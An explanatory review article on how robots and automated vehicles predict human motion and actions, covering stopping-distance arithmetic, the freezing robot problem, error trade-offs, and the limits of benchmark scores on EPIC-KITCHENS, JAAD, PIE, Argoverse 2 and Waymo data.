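# Machine prediction of human behaviour in robots and automated vehicles: why it matters for safety and what it needs beyond benchmark accuracy

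## Why robots and automated vehicles have to predict people

In robotics, human behaviour prediction means forecasting what nearby people will do over the next seconds or minutes, so that a machine can plan its own movements around them. It matters most for collaborative robots and automated driving systems. A collaborative robot, usually an arm, shares a workspace with people, with no fence between them. An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task within set conditions, such as certain roads and weather. Mobile robots that carry goods or guide visitors also need to predict what people will do, but they move at walking pace. In the survey *Human Motion Trajectory Prediction*, Rudenko, Palmieri and colleagues (2019) point out that the problem is harder for cars, since they are heavier and faster and can do more harm.

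Robots and automated vehicles have to predict people because they take time to stop or turn, and people keep moving in the meantime. A machine that responds only to where people are now responds late. But predictions can be wrong, and a model that predicts recorded people well may still steer a machine badly among people who weren't in the recordings.

### From sensing to movement

Cameras and laser scanners sense the machine's surroundings, and tracking software turns their output into a list of people with positions and speeds. A predictor uses each person's recent track to forecast how they will move next. The planner uses these forecasts to choose the machine's own path, and a controller turns that path into commands for the motors or brakes. A fraction of a second later, the process repeats with new observations.

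*Experimental Evaluation of Human Motion Prediction* (2020) shows how a prediction feeds into the motion of a small robot arm. The system tracked only the person's right wrist. One module forecast the wrist's path, and a second used that forecast to produce the arm's path. The experimenters could therefore swap four different predictors into the first module without changing the rest of the robot.

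Rudenko and colleagues describe three kinds of prediction method. Physics-based methods project a person's present motion forward with equations of movement, and pattern-based methods learn from recorded paths how people tend to move. Planning-based methods estimate where a person is heading and compute likely routes there. Rudenko and colleagues also state an assumption they call typical of the field, that people move towards goals and do not behave erratically. Without it the problem would be much harder, perhaps ill-posed. The assumption is mathematically reasonable, but a safety system should be able to cope with people who stumble or suddenly turn back.

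### What the machine forecasts

Action anticipation means predicting a person's next action before it starts, usually from video. *Human Action Anticipation* (Lai, Toyer and colleagues, 2024) surveys the methods. Short-term methods mostly predict about a second ahead, while long-term methods, many of them tested on cooking videos, commonly predict half a minute to three minutes ahead.

Motion prediction forecasts where a person, limb or vehicle will be. The output may be a pedestrian's path along the ground or the joint movements of a worker at a bench. For example, in *Human Motion Prediction for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Falqueto, Basei and colleagues (2026) gave two neural networks six video frames of a person doing assembly work and had them forecast the next 60 frames, or two seconds.

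A robot that works with someone can use predictions of both the person's movements and their actions. Bulanti, Carfi and Mastrogiovanni (2026), in *Joint Prediction of Human Motions and Actions in Human-Robot Collaboration*, argue that the robot can use the geometry of the movements for safe control and the structure of the actions to decide which part of the task to do next. Their test used only simulated reaching. Wen, Zhang and Chew (2026), in *Anticipating daily human actions*, found that software did better when it first recognised the current action and then anticipated the next one than when it forecast the motion and inferred the action from it.

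Crossing prediction means judging whether a pedestrian will step into the road within a set time. *GLANCE-LT* (Vinkestijn and You, 2026) defines it as a judgement made from the vehicle, using video and the vehicle's own motion. A similar task at the workbench is predicting what a hand is reaching for. In *Fast Motion Prediction for Collaborative Robotics*, Pérez-D'Arpino and Shah (2016) predicted the target correctly 70% of the time after watching 0.4 seconds of the reach.

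*Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion* (2026) stresses the difference between intending to cross, which is a decision in the pedestrian's head, and later being on the road. A pedestrian may fully intend to cross but wait at the kerb until the car has gone by. A model that predicts no crossing is then correct, but only because the car kept going. If the car had slowed, the pedestrian might have crossed in front of it.

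### How far ahead

The prediction horizon is how far ahead in time a forecast reaches, and the useful horizon depends on the machine. It is short for a robot arm that only has to stop in time. The arm in *Safe physical HRI* (2019) took 0.1 seconds to react to a stop signal and another 0.43 seconds to come to rest. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.85 m in those 0.53 seconds, and this distance is included in the protective distance the arm has to keep.

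A robot arm has to predict further ahead if it is to do more than stop. In experiments in *Integrating Uncertainty-Aware Human Motion Prediction into Graph-Based Manipulator Motion Planning* (2024), a robot that used only the current position of a person's arm changed course abruptly. When it used a forecast that the person, having put down one screwdriver, would reach for another, it replanned early and moved more smoothly. Forecasts can also reduce the time a person spends waiting. *An NMPC-ECBF Framework for Dynamic Motion Planning and Execution* (2023) compared a robot that began planning only after the person's hand had arrived with one that used a forecast. With the forecast, the person's idle time fell from 26.3% to 4.1% of the task, while the robot's rose from 7.1% to 13.4%. This seems a good trade if the person's time is worth more than the robot's.

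A mobile robot at walking speed can usually stop within a step or two, so if it only needs to avoid collisions, predicting one to two seconds ahead, which Rudenko and colleagues call short-term, may be enough. Choosing a route through a station hall requires longer predictions. In *Long-Term Human Motion Prediction Using Spatio-Temporal Maps of Dynamics*, Zhu, Rudenko and colleagues (2025) use maps of how people usually move through a place to predict where people will walk up to 60 seconds ahead.

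Cars have the least room for error, and a little arithmetic shows why. Take a car at speed $v$ whose system needs a response time $t_r$ before the brakes bite, after which it slows at a constant rate $a$. It stops after a distance

$$d = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a} \quad\text{and a time}\quad t = t_r + \frac{v}{a}.$$

If a car travelling at 30 mph (13.4 m/s) takes 0.5 seconds to respond and then brakes firmly at 7 m/s² on a dry road, it travels 6.7 m before it starts to slow and another 12.8 m while braking, about 19.5 m in all. Stopping takes 2.4 seconds, in which a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s covers 3.4 m, roughly the width of a traffic lane.

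| Speed | Stopping distance | Time to stop | Pedestrian walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 10.2 m | 1.8 s | 2.5 m |
| 30 mph | 19.5 m | 2.4 s | 3.4 m |
| 40 mph | 31.8 m | 3.1 s | 4.3 m |
| 60 mph | 64.8 m | 4.3 s | 6.1 m |

Suppose the car responds only once the pedestrian is in its lane. If the car is travelling at 30 mph and the pedestrian enters the lane 15 m ahead, the car is still doing about 18 mph when it reaches that point, and the pedestrian has walked another 1.8 m to the middle of the lane. To stop in time, the system had to act on a forecast while the pedestrian was still on the pavement or in the next lane. The car could also have avoided the collision by driving more slowly, since at 20 mph it would have stopped with almost 5 m to spare.

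Vinkestijn and You reach a similar figure from the braking performance that UN and US rules require of new cars. A surprised driver needs 2.5 to 3.4 seconds to stop from 30 to 70 km/h, so in their view a vehicle needs to predict a crossing two to four seconds ahead. Most research has studied shorter predictions, which are easier. Of the 40 papers on crossing prediction that they counted, 14 tested predictions more than two seconds ahead, and seven reached four seconds.

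Predicting further ahead is harder because the evidence is different. In dashcam recordings from Toronto, Vinkestijn and You looked at pedestrians four seconds before the moment of crossing or not crossing. Movement was a weak cue, since 38% of those who went on to cross were moving towards the road, against 30% of those who did not. Head direction was a stronger one, with 73% of the crossers having their heads turned to the road, against 37% of the others. That is useful, but a car that slowed for every turned head would slow very often, including for over a third of the people who did not cross.

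### The freezing robot problem

A machine can be so cautious that it stops altogether. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, described this problem in mobile robots moving through crowds. Once the scene passes a certain level of complexity, the planner rates every path forward as unsafe, and the robot halts or makes needless detours, although a usable path typically exists. They called this the freezing robot problem. Trautman's doctoral thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013), sets out the argument in full.

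According to *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017), nearly every study before 2010 predicted what each person would do, then planned the robot's path between the predictions. Without new observations, the uncertainty about each person grows with every step of the forecast. On a map, the area where someone might be expands from a dot to a wide ellipse, and soon the ellipses cover the floor and leave the robot no path. The uncertainty seemed the obvious cause of the problem, so researchers tried to reduce it with better models of individual walkers or a cap on how far the ellipses could grow.

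Trautman replies that a dense enough crowd will freeze the robot however good the forecasts are. Suppose the planner knows every person's exact future path. It scores each robot path by its length plus penalties for collisions, and picks the path with the lowest score. Because the floor area is fixed, people's paths fill the floor as their number grows, and even the lowest score rises without bound. Adding uncertainty back can only make this worse, since it spreads possible collisions over more of the floor. Sometimes even a sparse crowd is enough to cause the problem. People walking shoulder to shoulder leave no gap, so the robot has to go around the whole row even if they would have let it through. In one run in a cafeteria, the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

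Yet people get through such crowds every day. Trautman and Krause argue that they do so by joint collision avoidance, in which each person shifts a little and a gap opens that nobody had predicted. The old design wrongly treated other people's paths as fixed and left the robot to fit in around them.

Their remedy is to plan jointly. Write $f^{R}$ for the robot's path, $f^{1},\dots,f^{n}$ for the people's paths and $z$ for the observations so far. The old design works from $p(f^{1},\dots,f^{n}\mid z)$, in which the robot does not appear at all. One could make the people's paths depend on the robot's, $p(f^{1},\dots,f^{n}\mid z, f^{R})$, on the assumption that everyone gives way. Trautman rejects this, because it credits the robot with full control of the crowd and would make it obnoxious and possibly dangerous. The thesis instead treats the robot as one more member of the crowd:

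$$p(f^{R}, f^{1},\dots,f^{n}\mid z).$$

Trautman builds this from a separate forecast for each person and for the robot, multiplied by a factor of the form $1-\alpha\exp(-d^2/2h^2)$, where $d$ is the distance between two of them, $h$ sets how far the effect reaches, and $\alpha$ is a number just below 1. The factor is close to zero when two paths almost touch and close to one when they are well apart, so the most likely combinations of paths are the ones where everybody leaves some room. The robot follows its own part of the most likely combination. If somebody keeps coming straight towards the robot, the observations gradually outweigh the assumption that this person will yield, and the robot goes around.

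Trautman tested cooperative planning in 488 runs in a university dining hall at busy times. A planner that did not model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the full cooperative version. The planner without cooperation was too cautious, and an overcautious robot may swerve wildly to avoid people instead of stopping, which is dangerous in a crowd. The cooperative version performed about as well as human remote operators at crowd densities reported as near one person per square metre in Trautman's thesis and as 0.8 in the journal article, *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015).

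The argument is convincing for dense crowds, but it doesn't follow that better forecasts are useless elsewhere. Trautman agrees that they work well when the crowd is sparse enough. A drawback of the remedy is that the robot's safety then depends partly on other people making room. A slow robot in a cafeteria has time to detect that someone won't move, but a car at 30 mph may not, because it needs 19.5 m to stop. *Frozone* (2020), a later paper, aims to reduce freezing in crowds of up to one person per square metre without assuming that anyone cooperates.

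### Two ways to be wrong

A machine may hit someone whose movement it failed to predict. It can also predict a movement that never happens, and brake, stop or swerve unnecessarily. This second error matters even though it seems minor by comparison, because machines have many more chances to make it and a car that brakes hard without reason can be hit from behind.

When a factory robot stops for people, output is lost. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran an unfenced soldering robot on a motor production line. It slowed when a worker came near and stopped when one came closer, responding to where people were without forecasting their movements. The robot needed 159 seconds per motor, excluding slowdowns and safety pauses. It made 108 motors in about 5 hours 10 minutes, or 172 seconds each, which is 8% longer. Some of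 the extra time was ordinary waiting for material, and all the authors work for the robot's maker, so the figure is only a rough guide to how much working around people slows production.

A single accuracy score does not show how many of a predictor's errors are missed crossings and how many are false alarms. Suppose 1,000 pedestrians are near the kerb and 100 of them cross. Predictor A misses 50 of the crossers and raises no false alarms. Predictor B identifies all 100 but also flags 50 people who do not cross. Both are right about 950 people, so both score 95%, but a car relying on predictor A would fail to brake for half the people who step out. A program that always predicted "will not cross" would score 90% while missing every crosser.

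Which balance is right depends on the costs. Let $p$ be the probability that the person crosses, $C$ the cost of a collision and $B$ the cost of a needless stop, and assume that braking does prevent the collision. Braking is then worth it when $pC > (1-p)B$, that is, when

$$p > \frac{B}{B+C}.$$

If a collision is a thousand times worse than a needless stop, the car should brake whenever the probability of a collision is above about 0.1%. With a vague predictor, the car could end up braking for nearly everyone on the pavement and come to a standstill. A more precise predictor would put most people clearly below that threshold. Better prediction therefore helps, but how much depends on how the planner uses it.

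The rule also needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that predicted events happen about as often as the model's probabilities imply. Of all the pedestrians to whom a model gives a 1% chance of crossing, about one in a hundred should cross. If the model gave those same pedestrians a 0.05% chance instead, its accuracy would barely fall, but the car would not brake for any of them.

Averages can also hide large errors in forecasts of position. The best of the three methods that Falqueto and colleagues compared had a mean error of 72 mm, but one error in twenty was larger than 182 mm. For the worst method, the figures were 111 mm and 344 mm. These figures also leave out the direction of the error, which matters because a hand 18 cm closer to a robot arm than forecast poses a different risk from one 18 cm further away.

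All these scores also depend on where the test data came from. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the situations where it is used, as when a model trained on Toronto pedestrians is used in a city where people cross between moving cars. Most of the scores above come from open-loop tests, which compare forecasts with recordings without any machine acting on the forecasts. In a closed-loop test, the machine repeatedly acts on its forecasts and is scored on what it does.

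People react to what machines do. In *PrediFlow*, Tian, Zheng and Liang (2025) improved their forecasts of how people move while taking apart desktop computers beside a robot by using the robot's recent movements as well as the person's. But they measured the improvement on recordings, which can't show how the person would have reacted if the robot had moved differently.

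## What prediction benchmarks measure and what their scores leave out

Tian and colleagues scored their forecasts on recordings, which is normal practice. Most published scores for predicting people come from public benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of recordings with labels for what happened next, plus rules for what a model may see and how its answers are marked. The organisers usually split the recordings into a training set, a validation set for comparing versions of a model, and a test set for the final score. Some keep the test answers secret, so researchers upload their predictions to a server and receive only a score. The best-known benchmarks are all open-loop tests.

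| Benchmark | What the model sees | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC-KITCHENS-100 | First-person video, ending 1 s before an action | The next action, out of thousands |
| JAAD and PIE | About 0.5 s of dashcam video | Whether a pedestrian will cross, 1–2 s ahead |
| Argoverse 2 | 5 s of movement in traffic | Positions over the next 6 s |
| Waymo Open Motion Dataset | 1 s of movement in traffic | Positions over the next 8 s |

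### Naming the next action in a kitchen

EPIC-KITCHENS-100 is the main benchmark for action anticipation. It contains 100 hours of video in which 37 people cook and clean in 45 kitchens. Each of its 89,977 actions is labelled with a verb and a noun, such as "cut onion". *Streaming egocentric action anticipation* (2023) counts 3,806 different verb-noun pairs in the training and validation sets.

Often several next actions are plausible. Someone who has just opened the fridge may take out milk or eggs, so a model gets credit if the right action is among its top five answers. The score is called mean top-5 recall:

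$$\text{MT5R} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\;\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\mathbf{1}\big[\,c\in \text{Top5}(x_i)\,\big]$$

Here $C$ is the set of actions that occur in the test, $n_c$ is the number of clips where action $c$ comes next, $y_i$ is the true next action for clip $x_i$, and the bracket is 1 if that action is in the model's top five and 0 otherwise. Rare actions have the same weight as common ones. Suppose "take plate" comes next in 90 clips and "cut onion" in 10. A model that always lists "take plate" and never "cut onion" is right in 90% of clips, but its mean top-5 recall is 50%. So a score of 28% doesn't mean the model is right 28% of the time in an ordinary kitchen.

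Scores on the validation set have roughly tripled since 2020. *Action-Guided Attention for Video Action Anticipation* (Tai, Casarin and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 13.3% for RULSTM, a model from 2020. In 2025, Meta's video model V-JEPA 2 scored 39.7%, 12 points above the previous best. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, hid parts of each clip in more than a million hours of internet video and trained the model to predict an abstract description of the missing parts. They then left the model fixed and trained only a small classifier on the kitchen videos. In October 2026, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Next-Frame Prediction*, reported 45.5% for VANE, which learns by predicting the next frame.

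Scores are much lower on the hidden test set. *JFAA* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that won the 2026 challenge with 27.95%. This score can't be compared directly with V-JEPA 2's because the two come from different videos. JFAA is built around V-JEPA 2.1, a successor to V-JEPA 2, and scored 39.6% on the validation set.

| Model | Validation | Hidden test | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
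| RULSTM (2020) | 13.3% | 11.2% | 16% |
| InAViT (2024) | 25.8% | 23.75% | 8% |
| AGA (2026) | 18.8% | 16.9% | 10% |
| V-JEPA 2 (2025) | 39.7% | – | – |
| JFAA (2026) | 39.6% | 27.95% | 29% |
| VANE (2026) | 45.5% | – | – |

The drop for JFAA is surprisingly large. If the test videos were just harder, the older models should have lost a similar share of their scores, but they lost far less. This comparison is rough, since teams often submit a stronger version to the server than the one they validate. Chu and colleagues used the validation set to choose among versions of their classifier, which inflates the validation score. But the ten training stages they list all scored between 38.8% and 39.6%, so the choice of stage explains less than a point of the drop. The choice among 20 classifiers at each stage may explain more. Wang and Xu (2026), in *TAP-JEPA*, came second with 27.91% after adding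 most of the validation videos to their training data, so a little more data of the same kind doesn't seem to close the gap. Until someone submits VANE to the server, it is hard to know how much of its lead would remain on the test videos.

The leaderboard also has a score for people who do not appear in the training videos. JFAA scored 30.9% on them, above its overall score. This score averages over only the actions those people happened to perform, so the higher result doesn't show that unfamiliar people are easier to predict.

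The benchmark also may not require much forecasting. Assran and colleagues gave their classifier V-JEPA 2's description of the observed video, its forecast of the next moment, or both. The classifier did nearly as well with the description alone as with both, and much worse with the forecast alone. They concluded that the task mostly requires understanding the scene. Recall also fell sharply when they predicted two, four and ten seconds ahead instead of one. One second is enough for the robot arm in *Safe physical HRI* to stop, but it leaves little time to rearrange a shared task.

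The score also does not depend on how much an error matters. In one clip, JFAA's first answer was "wash plate" when the person was about to wash a cloth. In another, Wang and Xu's system answered "take onion" when the person was about to cut the onion. A robot reaching for the same chopping board could ignore the first mistake, but the second would leave it unprepared for the person to use a knife.

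### Judging whether a pedestrian will cross

JAAD and PIE are collections of dashcam video for crossing prediction. The smaller of JAAD's two versions has 495 pedestrians who cross and 191 who don't, and the full version adds 2,100 people who were visible and did not cross (Li and Müller, 2025, *ACIT*). Since only 495 of the 2,786 people in the full version cross, a program that always answers "will not cross" is right for 82% of the people in it.

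Published accuracies on the full version are not far above that. ACIT reached 89%, and ADAPT (Rahman, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction*) reached 91%.

The comparison needs one check, because the benchmark counts short windows of video instead of people. A new window starts every three frames, so one pedestrian can supply about ten windows that largely overlap. Rahman and colleagues don't give the share of windows that end in a crossing, but their other scores imply it. Recall $r$ is the share of real crossings that the model flags, and precision $q$ is the share of its flags that are right. If $\pi$ is the share of windows with a crossing, the errors are the missed crossings plus the false alarms:

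$$1-\text{accuracy} = \pi(1-r) + \pi r\left(\frac{1}{q}-1\right)$$

With an accuracy of 0.91, recall of 0.78 and precision of 0.74, $\pi$, the share of windows labelled as crossings, is about 0.18. The program that never predicts a crossing would therefore have an accuracy of about 82% on windows too.

In 1,000 windows with 182 crossings, ADAPT catches 142 of the crossings and raises 50 false alarms. The trivial program never predicts a crossing, so it catches none, yet its accuracy is only nine points lower. A model can even be less accurate than the trivial program while catching more crossings than ADAPT. PCPA, a model from 2021, was right only 77% of the time but caught 83% of the crossings, with about four times as many false alarms as ADAPT.

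Always predicting "will cross" would be right for 72% of the people in the smaller version of JAAD, while ACIT was right 70% of the time. However, ACIT's precision and recall imply that only about 62% of its test windows were crossings, so 62% is a fairer baseline. A better guide is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen crosser a higher score than a randomly chosen non-crosser. Guessing gives 0.5. On the smaller version, ACIT scored 0.62 and ADAPT, a newer model, scored 0.70 according to its results table (0.73 according to its abstract). So when both people are near the road and might plausibly cross, ADAPT still ranks them in the wrong order about three times in ten. On the full version, ADAPT scored 0.85, below the 0.87 already reached by PIT, a model from 2023.

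On PIE, ADAPT had an accuracy of 92% and an AUC of 0.90, but comparisons with earlier models need care. ADAPT's figures imply that about 23% of the windows were crossings, while the figures in the same table for MTMGN, a 2024 model, imply about 68%. The two papers can't have counted the same windows in the same way. Perhaps one of them treated "will not cross" as the event to detect.

Rahman and colleagues count a prediction as "will cross" when the model gives a probability of 50% or more, so their precision and recall apply to a car that brakes only at that threshold. A car that took into account how harmful a collision would be would brake at a far lower probability. AUC covers all thresholds, but it depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every probability from a well-calibrated model would leave its AUC unchanged, even though the probabilities would now be too low.

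### Forecasting positions in traffic

Argoverse 2 has about 250,000 scenes from six US cities, each 11 seconds long. A model is given five seconds of movement and forecasts the path of one chosen road user over the next six, at ten positions a second. It may give six forecasts, each with a probability. In the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, the model forecasts eight seconds of movement from one second of history, for up to eight road users per scene.

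Let $\hat{y}^{k}_t$ be the position in forecast $k$ at step $t$, $y_t$ the actual position, and $T$ the number of steps. The average displacement error (ADE) of one forecast, and the minADE of $K$ forecasts, are

$$\text{ADE}_k=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{y}^{k}_t-y_t\rVert,\qquad \text{minADE}_K=\min_{k\le K}\,\text{ADE}_k.$$

The final displacement error (FDE) is the distance between the forecast and true positions at the last step, and minFDE is the smallest FDE among the forecasts. The miss rate is the share of cases in which every forecast ends more than 2 m from the true position.

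Taking the best of several forecasts is reasonable, because the future is open. At a junction a car may turn or go straight on, and a model that forecasts both shouldn't lose marks for the turn that didn't happen. But the scorer picks the best forecast with knowledge of what happened, and a planner has no such knowledge. Suppose a pedestrian at the kerb sets off at once and walks straight across at 1.65 m/s. A model gave these six forecasts:

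| Forecast | Probability | ADE |
|---|---|---|
| Waits at the kerb | 70% | 5.0 m |
| Walks left along the pavement | 10% | 7.1 m |
| Walks right along the pavement | 8% | 7.1 m |
| Waits two seconds, then crosses | 6% | 2.8 m |
| Crosses at an angle of 45° | 4% | 3.9 m |
| Crosses at once, at 1.52 m/s | 2% | 0.4 m |

The minADE is 0.4 m, an excellent score, even though the forecast the model rated most likely is off by 5 m on average and has the pedestrian standing on the pavement. The case doesn't count as a miss either, because the last forecast ends 0.8 m from where the pedestrian actually ended up. A planner that takes all the forecasts into account could still use this output well, since the three crossing forecasts add up to 12%, which is enough reason to slow down if the probabilities are calibrated. A planner that followed only the top forecast would not slow down.

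Real models show the same kind of gap. *PanguMotion* (2026) reports both figures for the RealMotion model on the Argoverse 2 validation set. The best of its six forecasts was off by 0.67 m on average and 1.30 m at the end. Its most likely forecast was off by 1.65 m on average and 4.10 m at the end, which is more than the width of a lane.

One remedy is a score called brier-minFDE, which adds $(1-p)^2$ to the minFDE, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the closest forecast. In the example above the penalty is $0.98^2$, or 0.96. The penalty can never exceed 1, so even a model that gave the closest forecast zero probability is penalised only as much as it would be for a final position one metre further off. RealMotion's average penalty was 0.63. Giving six forecasts equal probabilities would always produce a penalty of $(5/6)^2$, or 0.69, so RealMotion's probabilities were only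 slightly more useful than equal ones for picking out the closest forecast. Some of this difficulty must come from real uncertainty about what drivers will do, which no model could remove.

Papers also differ in how they compute minADE. The usual method reports the smallest average error among the forecasts. *Intra-Agent Motion and Inter-Agent Relation Learning for Map-Free Trajectory Prediction* (2025) instead picks the forecast with the smallest final error and reports that forecast's average error. If one forecast has an average error of 0.5 m and a final error of 1.5 m, and another has an average error of 0.7 m and a final error of 1.0 m, the usual method gives 0.5 m and the paper's method gives 0.7 m.

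Scoring one road user at a time creates a further problem. A model might forecast that a car goes first and the pedestrian waits, or that the pedestrian goes first and the car waits. If the scorer picks the best forecast for each of them separately, it can combine a moving car with a moving pedestrian, which is a collision that neither forecast contained. Argoverse 2 therefore has a second competition for joint forecasts. *DECAMP* (2025) writes its main measure as

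$$\text{avgMinFDE}=\min_{k}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\lVert \hat{y}^{k}_{n,T}-y_{n,T}\rVert,$$

so the scorer has to choose a single forecast $k$ for all $N$ road users together. This is closer to what a planner needs.

An average score can also hide errors on road users who are rare in the test set. *Learned versus Kinematic Trajectory Prediction under Reduced Observation Frequency* (2026) breaks down the 24,984 test scenes of Argoverse 2 by the type of road user whose path the model forecasts. That road user is a vehicle in 22,932 scenes and a pedestrian in only 1,589, about 6%. If a model's average error for pedestrians doubled from 0.3 m to 0.6 m, its overall average error would rise by only 2 cm. A small improvement on vehicles could offset that rise, so a team looking only at the overall score could easily miss the problem.

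Recent gains on Argoverse 2 are about that size. *LANet* (2025) lists test minADE scores of 0.88 m for an early model called THOMAS and 0.73 m for a later one called MTR. *IMR* (2026) improved on the previous best joint score by 0.06, and *Driving, Fast or Slow?* (2026) describes an add-on that changed most overall scores by less than one per cent. An improvement of 6 cm in every forecast would make no practical difference, because a pedestrian walks that far in 0.04 seconds. But the same average gain could come from improving the forecast by 6 m in one scene in a hundred, which might prevent a crash.

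The Argoverse 2 organisers have made the test answers public, so the credibility of a new high score depends partly on trust that the team did not tune its model to them.

### The straight line as a rival

A score means little without a simple method to compare it with. In motion prediction, the usual comparison is the constant velocity model, which assumes that people keep walking at their current speed and in their current direction. Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2020) found in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* that this model could match or beat the leading neural networks on the standard pedestrian recordings of the time. They argued that knowing a walker's earlier movements improved predictions very little once the most recent step was known, and that the networks had partly learned the layout of the places in the training data.

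Uhlemann, Fent and Lienkamp (2023) reached a milder version of the same conclusion in *Evaluating Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Methods*. Simple models were still competitive when each method had to give a single forecast. The result doesn't carry over to every task. A straight-line forecast can't represent two possible futures, and for a car on a bend it leads off the road within seconds, so learned models have clear room to do better in such cases.

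Straight-line predictions score well partly because people mostly walk straight, and the most common cases dominate an average. In a hypothetical set of 100 pedestrians, 95 keep going along the pavement and five turn into the road. A constant-velocity model is off by 0.2 m for the 95 and 3 m for the five, an average error of 0.34 m. A learned model is off by 0.35 m and 1 m respectively, an average of 0.38 m. The learned model scores worse on the benchmark, although its error is a third as large for the people the car might hit. Argoverse 2 is similarly skewed, since the road user travels straight in 74% of its test scenes.

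The 2020 result could mean that the networks had learned little about how people move, or that the test barely measured what they had learned. Separate scores for people who turn, stop or step out would help determine which is true, and they take almost no computation.

### What benchmarks are good for

Benchmarks are still useful because they give researchers shared data. Without it, each team would test on its own recordings, and nobody could tell whether a method scored higher because it was better or because its test was easier. Tai and colleagues, for example, compared five methods on EPIC-KITCHENS-100 using the same videos and image features, so the difference between RULSTM's score of 13.3% and their own method's 17.5% must come from the methods. The benchmark also showed that a general video model could beat systems designed specifically to anticipate actions, which was not obvious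 in advance.

Benchmarks also let a team easily rerun thousands of scenes after every change to its model, without endangering pedestrians when the model gets one wrong. A hidden test set adds a further check, as the 12-point gap between JFAA's two scores shows. A bad score is informative, since there is little reason to expect a model that can't rank pedestrians who cross above those who don't in ordinary dashcam video to do better on the road. A good score is weaker evidence, and it doesn't establish that the model leads to better driving.

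Some omissions would be easy to fix. *Streaming egocentric action anticipation* points out that the usual rules treat a prediction as available the moment the video ends, however long the computation takes. A model that needs half a second to predict one second ahead gives only half a second of warning. The paper proposes scoring each prediction at the time it would arrive. Rahman and colleagues report that ADAPT takes 17 milliseconds per window, in which a car at 30 mph travels about 23 cm, so the delay hardly matters for that model.

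Rare events are harder to add. At 11 seconds each, 250,000 scenes come to about 764 hours, which someone who drives an hour a day would take about two years to drive. Most people drive for longer than that without hitting anyone, so even a dataset of this size probably contains very few of the moments that lead to a collision.

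## Tests on people, places and datasets a model has not seen

Most benchmark scores come from test recordings made in the same places and with the same cameras as the training recordings. In use, a robot or vehicle also encounters people and places that are not in those recordings. To estimate how well a model will perform there, researchers train it on one dataset, city, kitchen or group of people, test it on another, and compare the result with its score on familiar recordings. The drop is often large, and the model that scores best on familiar recordings often isn't the best on unfamiliar ones.

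### How researchers split the data

If researchers split the overlapping video windows in PIE or JAAD at random, nearly identical windows of the same pedestrian end up in both the training and test sets. The model can then score well by recognising the pedestrian. Splitting by person keeps all of a person's clips in one set, and splitting by site does the same for all clips from a kitchen, factory or city. Vinkestijn and You found a random split in the public code of VMI, a crossing predictor, and replaced it before testing the model.

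Separate datasets can overlap too. The driving datasets nuScenes and nuPlan both include Boston and Singapore, so a model trained on one and tested on the other may have already seen some of the test streets. *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2026) avoided this overlap by training on only the Pittsburgh part of nuPlan.

The way a dataset is split can greatly change the result. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *ControlledShifts*, compared splits of about 45,000 scenes from the Waymo dataset. With a random split, the minADE of five models was on average only 0.4% higher on the test scenes than on the validation scenes. For a harder split, they held out the 15% of scenes with the most road users that human annotators had judged to have no effect on the car's behaviour. They then deleted these road users from the held-out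 scenes. Ideally, this would not affect a forecast of the car's path, but minADE rose by an average of 24%.

The deletions don't explain all of that rise. One of the five models was deliberately simple and took neither the map nor other road users as input, so the deletions could not affect it. Its error still rose by 6%, which suggests that the held-out scenes were harder even before the deletions.

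That simple model had the smallest percentage drop in performance of the five, but its error on the held-out scenes was 5.13 m. Wayformer's error rose by 23% but was still only 1.13 m. Because the size of the drop alone can be misleading, Navarro and colleagues give each model two scores, one for how far it beats the simple model and one for how well it maintains its performance from the random split.

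### Predicting crossings outside Toronto

In the most recent transfer test for crossing prediction, Vinkestijn and You trained every model on PIE, a set of clear-weather videos from Toronto, and tested it on the smaller version of JAAD, which has clips from several places in North America and Europe. Their own system, GLANCE-LT, uses a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. The prompt lists seven cues to check, including head direction, waiting at the kerb and the traffic light. GLANCE-LT can work alone or with TrEP or PVIM, two older models that rely on the pedestrian's position in the picture and the car's speed. ViCross is an earlier vision-language system.

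The table gives the AUC for predictions four and two seconds ahead. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | PIE, 4 s | JAAD, 4 s | PIE, 2 s | JAAD, 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrEP | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| PVIM | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| VMI | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| TAMformer (better of two retrained versions on PIE) | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| ViCross, as released | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.38 |
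| ViCross, retrained | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| GLANCE-LT alone | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| GLANCE-LT with PVIM | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| GLANCE-LT with TrEP | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.66 |

When predicting four seconds ahead on JAAD, none of the older models did much better than guessing. The retrained ViCross had the highest accuracy of any model in that test, 70%, because it rarely predicted a crossing. A program that never predicted one would have scored 66%. ViCross's other scores imply that it correctly predicted only about 15% of the crossings. At two seconds ahead, where crossings were more common, its accuracy was 50%.

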